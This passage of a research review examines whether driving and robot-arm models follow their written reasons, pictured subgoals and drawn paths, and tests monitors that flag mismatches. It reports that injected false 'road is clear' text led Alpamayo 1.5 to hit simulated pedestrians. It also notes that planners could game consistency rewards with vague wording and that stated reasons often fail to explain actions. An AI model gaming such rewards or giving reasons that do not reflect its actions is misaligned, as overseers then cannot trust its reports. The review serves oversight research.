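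AutoVLA's stated reasons match its driving more consistently than Alpamayo 1.5's do, but they have less influence on it. An overseer who compared only the two models' logs would trust AutoVLA's explanations, even though reversing one would hardly change where the car went. This is probably because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and the turn, without the word causing the turn.

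The result for the Alpamayo models is less reliable than it appears, because the test infers direction from the sideways position of the path's endpoint. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second around a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. After 6.4 seconds it has covered 64 metres and is about 4 metres to the right of the line it was pointing along at the start. Now suppose the model wrote that the car would nudge left to give a parked truck more room. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 2 metres wide can move at most 0.75 metres to the left of centre. The car could make that nudge and still end up more than 3 metres to the right, and the test would record a contradiction.

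This objection is inferred from the method and has not been measured, but two other sources make it plausible. When Foutter and colleagues had a language model label driving manoeuvres, they warned it that on a curving road the path "sweeps sideways even for pure lane-keeping". *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests run-time monitors on Alpamayo 1.5, found that the model rarely or never writes about nudges that leave the lane, so most of the nudges it does write about should be small. AutoVLA's left and right paths end so far apart that they are probably turns, and a bend in the road is much less likely to mask a turn than a small nudge.

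But curvature can't explain everything, because left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes. Nudges that lasted until the end of the path would then still separate the medians slightly. With only 155 scenes, several metres of scatter could hide that difference, and a car may return to the centre of its lane before the 6.4 seconds are over. Measuring each path from the centre of the lane instead of the car's starting direction would settle the question.

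The object-removal test by Manalu and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares two paths on the same road. They erased objects the models had cited: 157 for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Encouragingly, the models never cited an object after it was erased, but the new path didn't always match the new decision. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed nearly the same. The two sentences can't both be right about that path, whatever the shape of the road. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

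### Why other studies reach different answers

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, tested three of the same models and described Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as strongly causal. They replaced the model's text at every step while it drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. On an empty street, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made Alpamayo 1.5 plan to travel 0.35 to 0.39 metres less over two seconds, and text telling it to accelerate made it plan to travel 0.08 metres more. After 5.9 seconds of driving with text about a car that wasn't there, it had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. On another route, the model got stuck in all four attempts, with text that described imaginary speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished all four times. Using the same procedure to give each model its own text changed nothing,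 so the procedure itself didn't cause these effects.

ORION reacted to text too, but not to its meaning. When a passage it had written before braking was pasted into other moments of the drive, its planned path shortened by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's reasoning on that route, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

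Both groups therefore agree about ORION, and they disagree about Alpamayo 1.5 mostly over what counts as a large effect. In both studies, a single edit moved Alpamayo's planned path by tens of centimetres. Manalu and colleagues called this weak compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, while Nguyen and colleagues called it strong compared with the model's ordinary variation. Inserting false text at every step also lets small effects add up, as they would if a deployed car kept producing the same mistaken reason.

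The simulator probably also exaggerated the influence of text. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real-world footage, so CARLA's artificial images may have weakened the visual evidence relative to the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

They also measured this competition directly by putting an obstacle in the simulated road while telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The model always stopped when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. A few trials per condition can't establish a precise threshold, but they suggest that the text has the most influence when the visual evidence is weak.

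Nguyen and colleagues found the same split between agreement and influence when they compared each model's stated speed decisions with its driving. ORION's words matched its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13%, when it was approaching a stopped car in its lane. That rate is low partly because the model often slowed to a crawl early and then kept writing that it should slow down. ORION's high score seems to be another case of words and driving responding separately to the same scene.

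Other studies test different things, and their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what causes a car's behaviour. In one example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is a cause of the car's motion, the pedestrian could become one by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such relationships in real scenes and 1,000 reference paths for altered versions, such as one where the light is red.

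The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models with the same language backbone, so training on driving seems to have weakened this ability. When told about a hypothetical change, most models either overreacted or planned the same path as before. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at adjusting their paths.

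Chembu and colleagues conclude that a fluent rationale is no evidence of causal understanding. Their results support this, but they didn't edit any model's reasoning, so the results don't show whether a model's path follows the text it writes first. A model might do badly on questions about red lights and still brake whenever it writes "brake". The lack of a correlation across about a dozen models is also weak evidence about how any one of them works.

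Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, instead added noise, fog or a change in brightness to the camera images in 1,996 scenes and recorded how Alpamayo-R1's sentence and path changed. When the sentence changed, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the sentence stayed the same (21.8 metres against 4.1). Each of these distances combines the deviations at all 64 waypoints, so the typical shift per waypoint was roughly 2.7 metres when the sentence changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

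A changed sentence is therefore a useful warning that the path has probably changed too. But poor images could degrade the sentence and the path separately, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. The two also do not always change together. Darkening the images changed 39% of the sentences but increased the average path error by only 5 centimetres.

There is some evidence that Alpamayo's action expert picks up information that its language model doesn't pass along in the usual place. *What Do They See?* (2026) erased objects from the images given to an Alpamayo model and traced the change through its layers. In some scenes, the path changed substantially, but the token that marks the handoff to the trajectory module hardly changed.

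Priyadershi and Frtunikj also switched off Alpamayo-R1's reasoning by limiting its output to one token. Path errors were 11.8% lower on average with reasoning on. This seems to contradict an earlier study by Song and colleagues, *More than meets the eye?* (2025). According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's group trained its own driving models with and without reasoning, images and background text. Planning could stay accurate without the reasoning or even the images, but got worse without the background text, and the group called reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator".

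One experiment removed reasoning during training, and the other removed it afterwards. A model that never learned to write reasons can develop other ways to plan, whereas one that always writes them may perform worse when it suddenly can't. Neither result shows whether a car that writes "nudge left" will nudge left, because both experiments varied whether the model wrote reasons, not what it wrote.

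### Can training make the reasons count?

Ordinary training does not directly reward a model for making its words and actions agree. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes one objective that trains Alpamayo's language model to reproduce a reference sentence and a separate one that trains its action expert to reproduce a recorded path. Both parts can score well even if the action expert does not use the sentence. Developers have therefore tried to reward agreement through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes those that score well more likely.

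NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* is an early example. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) reports that *Alpamayo-R1*'s method includes a reinforcement-learning stage that rewards consistency between reasoning and action. Foutter and colleagues call this reward a heuristic check.

The name Alpamayo-R1 causes confusion because the released model with that name apparently wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both report that it had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples, and that Alpamayo 1.5 had reinforcement learning as well. Manalu and colleagues write that this is the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language backbone and more training data.

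If the first description is right, comparing the two models is a fairly clean test of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues found that edited text had effects three to five times as strong in Alpamayo 1.5 as in Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues found that the "swap" and "negate" edits moved Alpamayo 1.5 about six times as far as Alpamayo-R1. So rewarding agreement may well have increased the text's causal influence. If the second description is right, the better backbone or the extra data could explain some of the difference. The direction test also didn't show the agreement that the reward was meant to produce. Both models scored close to 50%, though bends in the road may have hidden any agreement.

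Foutter and colleagues also examined the Alpamayo reward. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning and noted whether each explanation fitted the scene. The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the reasoning had also improved. But it often improved where both explanations were equally wrong about the scene, and even where the earlier explanation was better, so better driving doesn't show that a model reasons better.

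They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to supply a more detailed reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 reasoning traces, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for agreement on the five pairs in their consistency measure, such as justification and path. A smaller model learned to predict these labels and reached 87% balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent examples equal weight. Foutter and colleagues used this critic in the reward for a separate driving model:

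reward = −(average path error) + Σ log c(u, v) + format score.

Here c(u, v) is the critic's estimate of the probability that parts u and v of the trace agree, and the sum runs over the five pairs. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so one clear contradiction can outweigh four good matches.

The table compares this reward with several alternatives on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country not in the training data. The last column gives the share of traces that Gemini judged consistent on all five pairs.

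| What the training rewarded | Path error | Fully consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Own reasoning making own path more likely | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Own path being likelier with own reasoning than with swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

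Using Pinocchio's score as a reward raised consistency by 4 percentage points compared with rewarding resemblance to reference reasoning, and by 18 points compared with rewarding path accuracy. However, path error was about 4% higher than when path accuracy alone was rewarded.

Rewarding agreement between a planner's text and its path may not make the text affect the path. The planner can earn this reward by making its path follow its text, but it can also write text that better predicts a path it would have chosen anyway. The second row of the table shows how easily the latter could happen, since rewarding path accuracy alone raised consistency by nearly 16 points even though that reward did not depend on the text.

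Foutter and colleagues told Gemini to count a justification as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about motion. A planner could therefore also score higher by writing vague phrases such as "proceed with care" more often, while giving an overseer less information. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from the planner learning Gemini's labelling habits.

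The reward that compares a planner's own reasoning with swapped reasoning comes closest to rewarding causal influence, because it is higher when the planner's path depends on what it wrote. Training with it produced almost the same consistency as training on path accuracy alone. But the comparison scores all six planners on agreement, so it can't show which one relies most on its text. Running Manalu and colleagues' edits on these planners would test that directly.

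Foutter and colleagues tested their planner on unusual hazards. They used an image generator to add a fire, a car driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist to 66 real scenes, and had Gemini judge whether the reasoning and the path both responded to the hazard. Both did in 7.6% of scenes for the planner trained with Pinocchio, and in 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Their claim of a 1.6-fold improvement is based on about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance.

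In the same test, the Pinocchio planner's path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or 21 of 66. In about 16 of those 21, then, the car acted sensibly but its reasoning didn't properly account for what it did. Even after training for consistency, most of the planner's good responses to rare hazards seem to have bypassed its written reasoning.

### Designs that force the link

In *dVLM-AD*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture instead of only the reward. Their model starts with a template of blanks for the scene description, the manoeuvre and the waypoints, and fills in all of them over repeated passes. Each part can therefore influence the others, whereas an ordinary language model can't revise a sentence after it has begun the path. They report 9% better consistency between manoeuvre and path than with a conventional model.

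This flexibility is a drawback for oversight because, if the manoeuvre and the path disagree halfway through, the model can change the word for the manoeuvre to fit the path. The output is then consistent, but the word describes the path instead of determining it. Ma and colleagues also found that the number of blanks reserved for the manoeuvre could affect what the model wrote. With three blanks, it might write "right lane change" where "keep lane" was correct, because the longer phrase filled the space. They added a way for the model to use fewer blanks.

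Commit2Drive tries to make the path follow the text. Zhang, Shum and Breckon restrict the model's decision to one of four words (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule can assign one of the same four words to any path. A path counts as "stop" if the car ends below 0.5 metres per second, as "slow" or "accelerate" if its speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as "keep" otherwise. These decisions are much less vague than free text, and checking them against the path doesn't require a language model as a judge.

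Whether a planner follows the written decision depends mostly on its training data. In ordinary recordings, each scene comes with one decision and one path, so a planner can learn to produce the right path from the images and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated a separate path for every decision that was safe and legal in a scene. A car approaching a junction might have one recorded path that continues and an artificial one that stops. The camera images are identical for both, so the planner has to use the decision to produce the right path.

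They then tested whether the stated decision affects the planned path by forcing the decision to a different value. Commit2Drive's path followed the forced decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. Without forcing, the stated decision and planned speed disagreed in 1.8% of frames for Commit2Drive and 83.5% for MindDrive. In one simulated drive, MindDrive kept outputting decisions to maintain a slow or moderate speed while its planned speed rose, until the car hit a pedestrian. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model without the artificial paths, disagreement rose from 2.0% to 25.0%, a larger increase than from removing any other component.

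This is the strongest evidence so far that a driving model can follow what it writes, but it covers only speed, not steering. The planner also receives its own hidden state, computed from the images, so the words aren't its only input. It has learned to follow the written decision when the two conflict. Zhang and colleagues state that nothing enforces this while the car drives, so the planner could still depart from the decision in an unfamiliar scene.

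A second gap lies between the plan and the car's later motion. Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from that motion in 52.4% of frames, because the car replans before it completes each path. The gap was smaller for another model, SimLingo, at 21.0%, although its words disagreed with its immediate plan in 49.3% of frames. An overseer who wants to know where the car will be in three seconds might learn more from SimLingo's words, even though Commit2Drive's words affect its plan much more.

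Forcing a decision also shows only that the decision controls the path, not that the stated reason produced the decision. Commit2Drive partly addresses this by turning its own detections into short factual sentences that rule out some decisions, such as accelerating when a detected red light is within reach. But if the detector misses the light, the model can still choose to accelerate, and its planner will very probably follow that decision.

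Nguyen and colleagues caused crashes by giving Alpamayo 1.5 text that described the road as clear. The attack worked because the model's driving follows its text. It would be less effective against ORION, because the meaning of ORION's text has so little effect on its driving. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking for hallucinated reasons before the text reaches the planner, or limiting how far the text can override the cameras when safety is at stake. The second option deliberately lets the cameras affect the driving without going through the text, so in the most dangerous moments the written reason would again not fully explain what the car did.

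## Do robot arms follow their written plans and pictured subgoals?

Robot arms are in some ways a clearer test than cars. A road usually leaves a car only a few sensible options, and the car's cameras show most of what it needs to choose between them. A table with a stove, a bowl and a wine bottle allows many tasks, and no camera image shows which one the operator wants. A plan that names the task is therefore more useful to an arm. Experiments show that arms use such plans, though not completely. Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulations and tabletop tasks.

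### Correcting a plan in words

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought written reasoning to VLAs in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a robot policy to write, before each action, a plan, the current subtask, the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects in the camera image. The positions are coordinates, so a program can plot them over the image.

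They also tested whether people could use this text to correct the robot. On the hardest tasks, the policy succeeded 32% of the time on its own. Success rose to 80% when a person could step in once per attempt with feedback, which was used to revise the policy's reasoning. Nobody had to retrain the model or interpret its activations.

The instruction was correct throughout this test and agreed with the corrected reasoning, so the result doesn't show which one the arm would follow if they conflicted. Zawalski and colleagues also caution that the policy could deviate from its plan.

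### A correct plan under a wrong instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues created such conflicts in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* using DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text before every ten movements. When instructed to turn on the stove, it writes where the stove and its knob are, and then that it needs to turn the knob. The researchers ran it on ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Goal benchmark, with 600 attempts in each of four conditions.

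| Instruction | Written plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two conditions had the same wrong instructions and starting positions. Supplying the correct plan raised success by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, with gains ranging from 10.0 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 points for turning on the stove. If the plan had only repeated what the camera showed, replacing it would have made no difference.

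The plan still had less influence than the researchers expected. They predicted before the run that success with the correct plan would be 5 to 15 points below the clean runs, but the gap was 38.0 points. Someone reading the plans in that condition would have seen a correct one before every movement, yet the robot failed in about four of ten attempts. DeepThinkVLA computes its movements from the image, the instruction and the plan together, so the wrong instruction could affect the movements directly.

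The bypass may not account for all 38 points. Trinh and colleagues note that the model may perform poorly when given two contradictory texts, and that the supplied plans entered the model by a slightly different route from its own plans. The 47.8 points are also hard to interpret, because the intervention both removed a wrong plan and supplied a correct one. Testing a wrong instruction with no plan would separate the two effects. Most of the wrong names also referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the arm often couldn't carry out the wrong instruction. It might have followed the plan less often if the wrong instruction had been possible to carry out.

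The relative influence of the two texts varies between models, so each model has to be tested separately. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that paired the reasoning of another policy, GraspVLA, with an instruction for a different task. GraspVLA completed the task described in its reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task. In general, if a correct plan can repair a robot's behaviour, a false plan can corrupt it through the same channel.

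The effect of the text depends heavily on how much the camera images reveal about the task. In an earlier run on all four LIBERO suites, a plan naming the wrong object lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks all take place in one scene with the same objects, so only language can determine the goal. LIBERO-Long has ten tasks in nine scenes, so a policy can nearly always infer the task from the images. In LIBERO-Object, the arm always puts an object in a basket, and the text specifies only which one. Each task also has its own scene, so a policy could learn to recognise the right object without reading its name.

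This fits the simulated driving tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which false text had the most effect when the visual evidence was weak. It also means a benchmark can make written plans look useless only because each scene reveals its task. A real kitchen counter is more like LIBERO-Goal, since the same objects could be used for many tasks. Plans may therefore matter more in a real kitchen than an average across benchmarks would suggest.

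### Pictures of the next step

Some robots generate a picture of how the scene should look shortly, then move to make the scene match it. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced SuSIE, an influential system that works this way. An image-editing model takes the current camera image and an instruction, such as putting a yellow pepper in a bowl, and edits the image to show the next stage of the task. A separate policy moves the arm towards that stage for a fixed number of steps, and then the editing model makes a new picture.

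In *CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), one model generates both the picture and the movements. Write s for the current image, l for the instruction, g for the pictured subgoal and a for the action. Both systems produce the picture from p(g | s, l), but they produce the action differently:

SuSIE: p(a | s, g)

CoT-VLA: p(a | s, l, g).

SuSIE's policy never receives the instruction, so it gets information about what the operator wants only through the picture. It gets information about the state of the scene from both the picture and the camera. In CoT-VLA, the model can also draw on the instruction directly when it generates actions, so the arm could carry out the instruction even if the picture showed something else.

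A third design, *ImageWAM* (2026), weakens the link between picture and action further. Its action module takes intermediate features from the image-editing process as input, not the finished picture. The picture comes from the same process, but an overseer who inspects it has to assume that it agrees with those features.

A pictured subgoal can show which object the gripper will hold, how it will approach that object and where the object will end up. If the robot is about to pick up the wrong vegetable, a person checking the picture should be able to see that before the arm moves. Pictures can also cause false alarms. SuSIE's editing model sometimes added nonexistent objects to the background, especially when it hadn't been trained on videos of people handling things. Black and colleagues found that the arm was fairly robust to these errors, apparently because the policy attended mostly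 to the gripper and the target object.

More seriously, a picture can look right even when the attempt is going to fail. In one set of tasks with unfamiliar objects, nearly all of SuSIE's failures were missed grasps or early drops rather than misunderstandings of the task. Black and colleagues also point out that they trained the editing model separately from the policy, so the model can generate an image of a state the arm cannot reach.

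Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026), in *PILOT*, provide the clearest figures on this. Their system generates a short video of the whole task from the current image and the instruction, then takes six evenly spaced frames as subgoals. To pursue a subgoal, a planner proposes many short sequences of movements and uses a learned model to predict the result of each. It looks for the sequence with the lowest cost

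J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²,

where ẑ is a list of numbers describing the predicted scene and z_g is the same kind of list for the subgoal picture. The robot makes the first movement and then plans again.

On a real arm, this system succeeded in 55 of 80 trials (68.8%). The researchers found that every generated video guiding the arm showed the task ending in success. An overseer who judged attempts by how their videos ended would therefore have approved all 80, including the 25 that failed.

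Part of the difficulty is that the planner moves on to the next picture after two rounds of planning and movement, whether or not the arm has reached the state shown in the current one. If the gripper misses a cup, the next picture may show the cup in the air while the real one is still on the table. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed schedule can prevent the robot from recovering after a failed grasp.

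### Changing the picture

In simulated PILOT experiments, Liu and colleagues also replaced the generated frames with frames from an expert's successful run from the same starting position, and kept everything else the same. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the success rate rose by 10 percentage points for short runs and by 30 for medium and long ones. On ten two-stage tasks from LIBERO, it rose from 60% to 88%.

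The pictures therefore have a large effect on how well the arm performs. The comparison doesn't show what was wrong with the generated ones, which may have been unreachable, badly timed or too blurred. The swap also only gave the arm a better route to the same goal, so it doesn't test whether the arm would do something different if the picture showed something different, which matters more for oversight.

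*SAGE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. The system first writes a plan as a series of scene graphs, which list objects and their relations, such as a red block on a blue one. Each step may change only one relation. Software then turns each graph into a picture by erasing the object that should move and pasting it into its new position. The policy receives this picture as its goal.

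The training demonstrations for each task always followed the same order, such as one fixed sequence of colours for a stack of blocks. The researchers then asked the arm for orders it had never performed. It succeeded in 20 to 26 of 30 attempts in each of four groups of tasks, while two policies that took language instructions never succeeded. To stack the blocks in a new order, the arm had to follow the pictures instead of its practised sequence, so its success is good evidence that the pictures determined what it did. The language policies had different architectures, so the comparison between pictures and words is less reliable.

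The scene graphs also help an overseer, because a program can check a rule such as "the gripper must be above an object before grasping it" much more easily in a list of relations than in a picture. The pasted picture may still misrepresent the graph, so passing this check doesn't guarantee a good subgoal.

The largest effect of any swap was in *Z-sight* (2026), whose model predicts features of a future camera frame and uses them to choose the robot's movements. Replacing these with features of the present frame, which in effect made the goal to change nothing, cut success from 97.7% to 7.05% over 2,000 simulated episodes. In ten trials on a physical robot, success fell from 90% to zero. In a related test on recorded data, supplying present-frame features raised the squared error of the predicted movements by only 28.3%. As in the simulated drives, a modest effect on each prediction can greatly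 change the outcome once the robot acts on its own predictions.

These features are internals, though, so the movements depend almost completely on a predicted future that an overseer can't see.

### Paths drawn on the camera image

A drawn path is more specific than a written plan and simpler than a pictured subgoal. MolmoAct, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, estimates the depth of the scene, draws the gripper's intended path as a line over the camera image, and then produces the movements. A user who dislikes the path can redraw it, which is easier than describing a route around a glass in words and much easier than painting a convincing picture of the next scene. The camera image and the instruction can still influence the movements, so it is necessary to test whether the arm follows a redrawn line, as with an edited sentence.

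Some evidence suggests that this kind of spatial detail also helps the robot. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* draws on 978,743 recorded robot trajectories, totaling about 2,600 hours. It concludes that effective reasoning has to turn an understanding of the scene into concrete guidance, such as a description of the gripper's movement or a path in the image. This is encouraging for oversight, because a program can compare a path with the arm's actual motion, whereas a general remark about the task may fit almost any motion. But a path can improve a model's training without controlling its later movements, so better performance doesn't show that the arm follows the path.

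A line on an image also leaves out distance from the camera. A camera places a point X metres to its right, Y metres up and Z metres in front of it at the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f depends on the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves this position unchanged. A line that ends on a cup could therefore mean that the gripper will touch the cup or stop in the air halfway between the camera and the cup. MolmoAct's depth estimate reduces this ambiguity for the model, but a person who sees only the line doesn't have that estimate.

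*ACoT-VLA* (2026) avoids the problem by having the model reason in robot movements, starting with a rough trajectory. The paper argues that text subtasks and goal images can't convey all the detail that precise action requires. The final stage receives the trajectory along with hidden guidance extracted from the model's internal representations. An overseer could plot the trajectory in three dimensions but couldn't read the hidden guidance.

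### A planner that writes and a policy that acts

In other robots, a planner model issues subgoals in text and a separate VLA carries them out. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks for such systems. Each task depends on something the robot can no longer see, such as which of several identical containers hides a green cube.

In one comparison, the simulator supplied the correct subgoals, which ruled out planner mistakes. One version of the policy received only words, such as an instruction to pick up the green cube, while the other also received the object's pixel coordinates. Average success was 49.6% with words alone and 84.1% with coordinates added, but the difference varied greatly between tasks.

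| Task | Words | Words and coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cube a set number of times | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Uncover a cube that a container hides | 33.1% | 98.8% |
| Place a cube on, say, the second target used in a video | 26.0% | 100.0% |
| Press a button as a moving cube reaches its target | 44.7% | 49.7% |
| Insert a peg as a video demonstrated | 10.0% | 15.6% |

Written subgoals were enough when the words identified the object. When several objects matched the description, coordinates almost completely solved the problem. Neither kind of subgoal helped much with split-second timing or with fitting a peg into a hole. Dai and colleagues also saw the policy handle the wrong objects in cluttered scenes, even though the subgoal was unambiguous.

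These tasks can show that the subgoals matter without anyone editing them. A policy that received only the current observation and the overall instruction succeeded in 17.9% of episodes. It had no way to determine which container to open, because that information was in earlier observations. The version with correct coordinates did far better because the subgoal supplied the missing information. That policy can get facts about the past only through the subgoal, but it also receives the camera images and the overall instruction, so it can bypass the subgoal for everything else.

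A readable subgoal can still be hard to check. "Pick up the container at row 63, column 152" is clear, but an overseer can't tell whether it is correct without having watched where the cube went. The planner may also give no reasons. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner and told it to output a single line with no explanation. Their software compares the line with a set of permitted templates before the policy receives it. This catches a badly formed command, but not a well-formed one that points to the wrong container.

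The system using Astra succeeded in 79.1% of episodes. An earlier system from Dai and colleagues, which used a small fine-tuned planner with the same kind of policy, succeeded in 32.7%. Correct subgoals would have raised the earlier system's success rate to 84.1%, so about three-quarters of its failures came from the planner and were in principle visible in the planner's text. The Astra system's success rate is only 5 points below that 84.1%. The comparison is rough because the two systems decide when to replan in different ways, but it suggests that better planners leave a larger share of failures in the execution, where reading the subgoals won't reveal them.

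Chen and colleagues have not yet determined whether their system's failures come from the planner, the policy or the model that detects when a subtask is finished. Errors in that third model could also mislead an overseer. If it wrongly marks a pickup as complete, the planner's record of progress becomes false, and later subgoals may look reasonable even though they depend on a pickup that never happened.

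### What each form leaves open

An overseer choosing between these artifacts has to consider what each one omits even when the robot follows it exactly.

| Artifact | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text subgoal | The task and the kind of object | Which of several similar objects, the route, the grip |
| Text with coordinates | The task and the exact object | The route, the grip, the timing |
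| Drawn path | The route as one camera sees it | Distance from the camera, the angle of the gripper, speed |
| Pictured subgoal | The gripper's pose and the objects' positions at one moment | The route to that moment, when it should arrive, anything out of view |

Combining written plans with pictured subgoals can fill some of the gaps. The model in *Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes what should happen next, generates a picture of it, writes how to get there, and then acts. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, the full sequence succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 67% for a version with only the picture and 69% for one with only a text subtask. Leaving out only the text about how to reach the pictured state lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, so a picture of the goal apparently doesn't give the arm enough help with the movement itself.

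The combination gives an overseer more to compare, since the picture can contradict either text. But Lu and colleagues removed parts of the sequence and didn't report editing them, so the result shows that the parts are useful but doesn't show whether the arm would follow an edited one. The training texts also came from a model that had seen the images from before and after each movement, so they explain movements that had already happened. The robot may have learned to produce similar explanations without relying on everything in them.

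None of the four forms in the table includes force. A picture of a gripper around an egg looks much the same whether the grip is gentle or about to break the shell, and a path to a hole doesn't show whether a peg will slide in or jam. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the peg task succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes, and 36 of the 41 failures were timeouts. The subgoals specify which end of the peg to grasp and where to insert it, but most of the difficulty seems to come once the peg touches the box.

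## Can a monitor catch or repair a bad plan before the machine moves?

A written plan can help a monitor even if it only partly controls the machine. If a car's written reasoning says it will stop but its planned path has it speeding up, at least one of the two is wrong, and software can detect the conflict before the car moves. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, separates checks that run before, during and after an action, and notes that the early ones usually accept, reject or rank proposals. Some researchers have gone further and corrected the plan while the model was still writing it.

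### Comparing a car's path with its stated reason

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested this kind of alarm on Alpamayo 1.5. They used a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real drives to collect 150 pairs of a written reason and the 6.4-second path that came with it. A path can't be judged against a reason that is wrong, so an annotator first assessed each reason without seeing the path. A reason counted as reliable if the camera images supported the claims behind the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre was safe, and it followed from those claims.

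A third of the reasons (50 of 150) were unreliable. In 43 of them, the images didn't support a claim, as when the text mentioned a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, six were incoherent, and some had two of these faults. Reasons about keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The reasons were therefore least reliable for lane changes, which are among the manoeuvres an overseer would most want to check.

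Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Yu, Feng and Elbaum built three monitors to detect these cases automatically.

The rule-based monitor translates the text and the path into labels from a fixed list and raises an alarm if they don't match. It recognises only 200 phrases, so it can miss an unfamiliar way of describing a turn. The ego-frame monitor gives the text and the waypoints to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. This monitor measures the waypoints from the car's starting position and heading, so the judge has no information about the shape of the road.

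The lane-aware monitor adds that information. It takes possible routes from a detailed map and selects the one with the smallest sum

Σ eₖ²,

where eₖ is the sideways distance between waypoint k and the centre of the lane. The judge then receives these distances along with the original waypoints. It still needs the waypoints because a car that wrongly turns right may stay perfectly centred on a route that turns right.

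In one example, Alpamayo's text stated that the car would nudge left because of a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the ego-frame monitor flagged a contradiction. The flag was wrong because the lane bent right, and the car did move left within it, from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left. A bend like this could also have caused errors in the direction test by Manalu and colleagues.

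The researchers compared the monitors by their F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of inconsistencies that the monitor catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The rule-based monitor scored 0.38. The other two scored higher with every judge.

| Judge | F1 with waypoints only | F1 with lane positions added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 |
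| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

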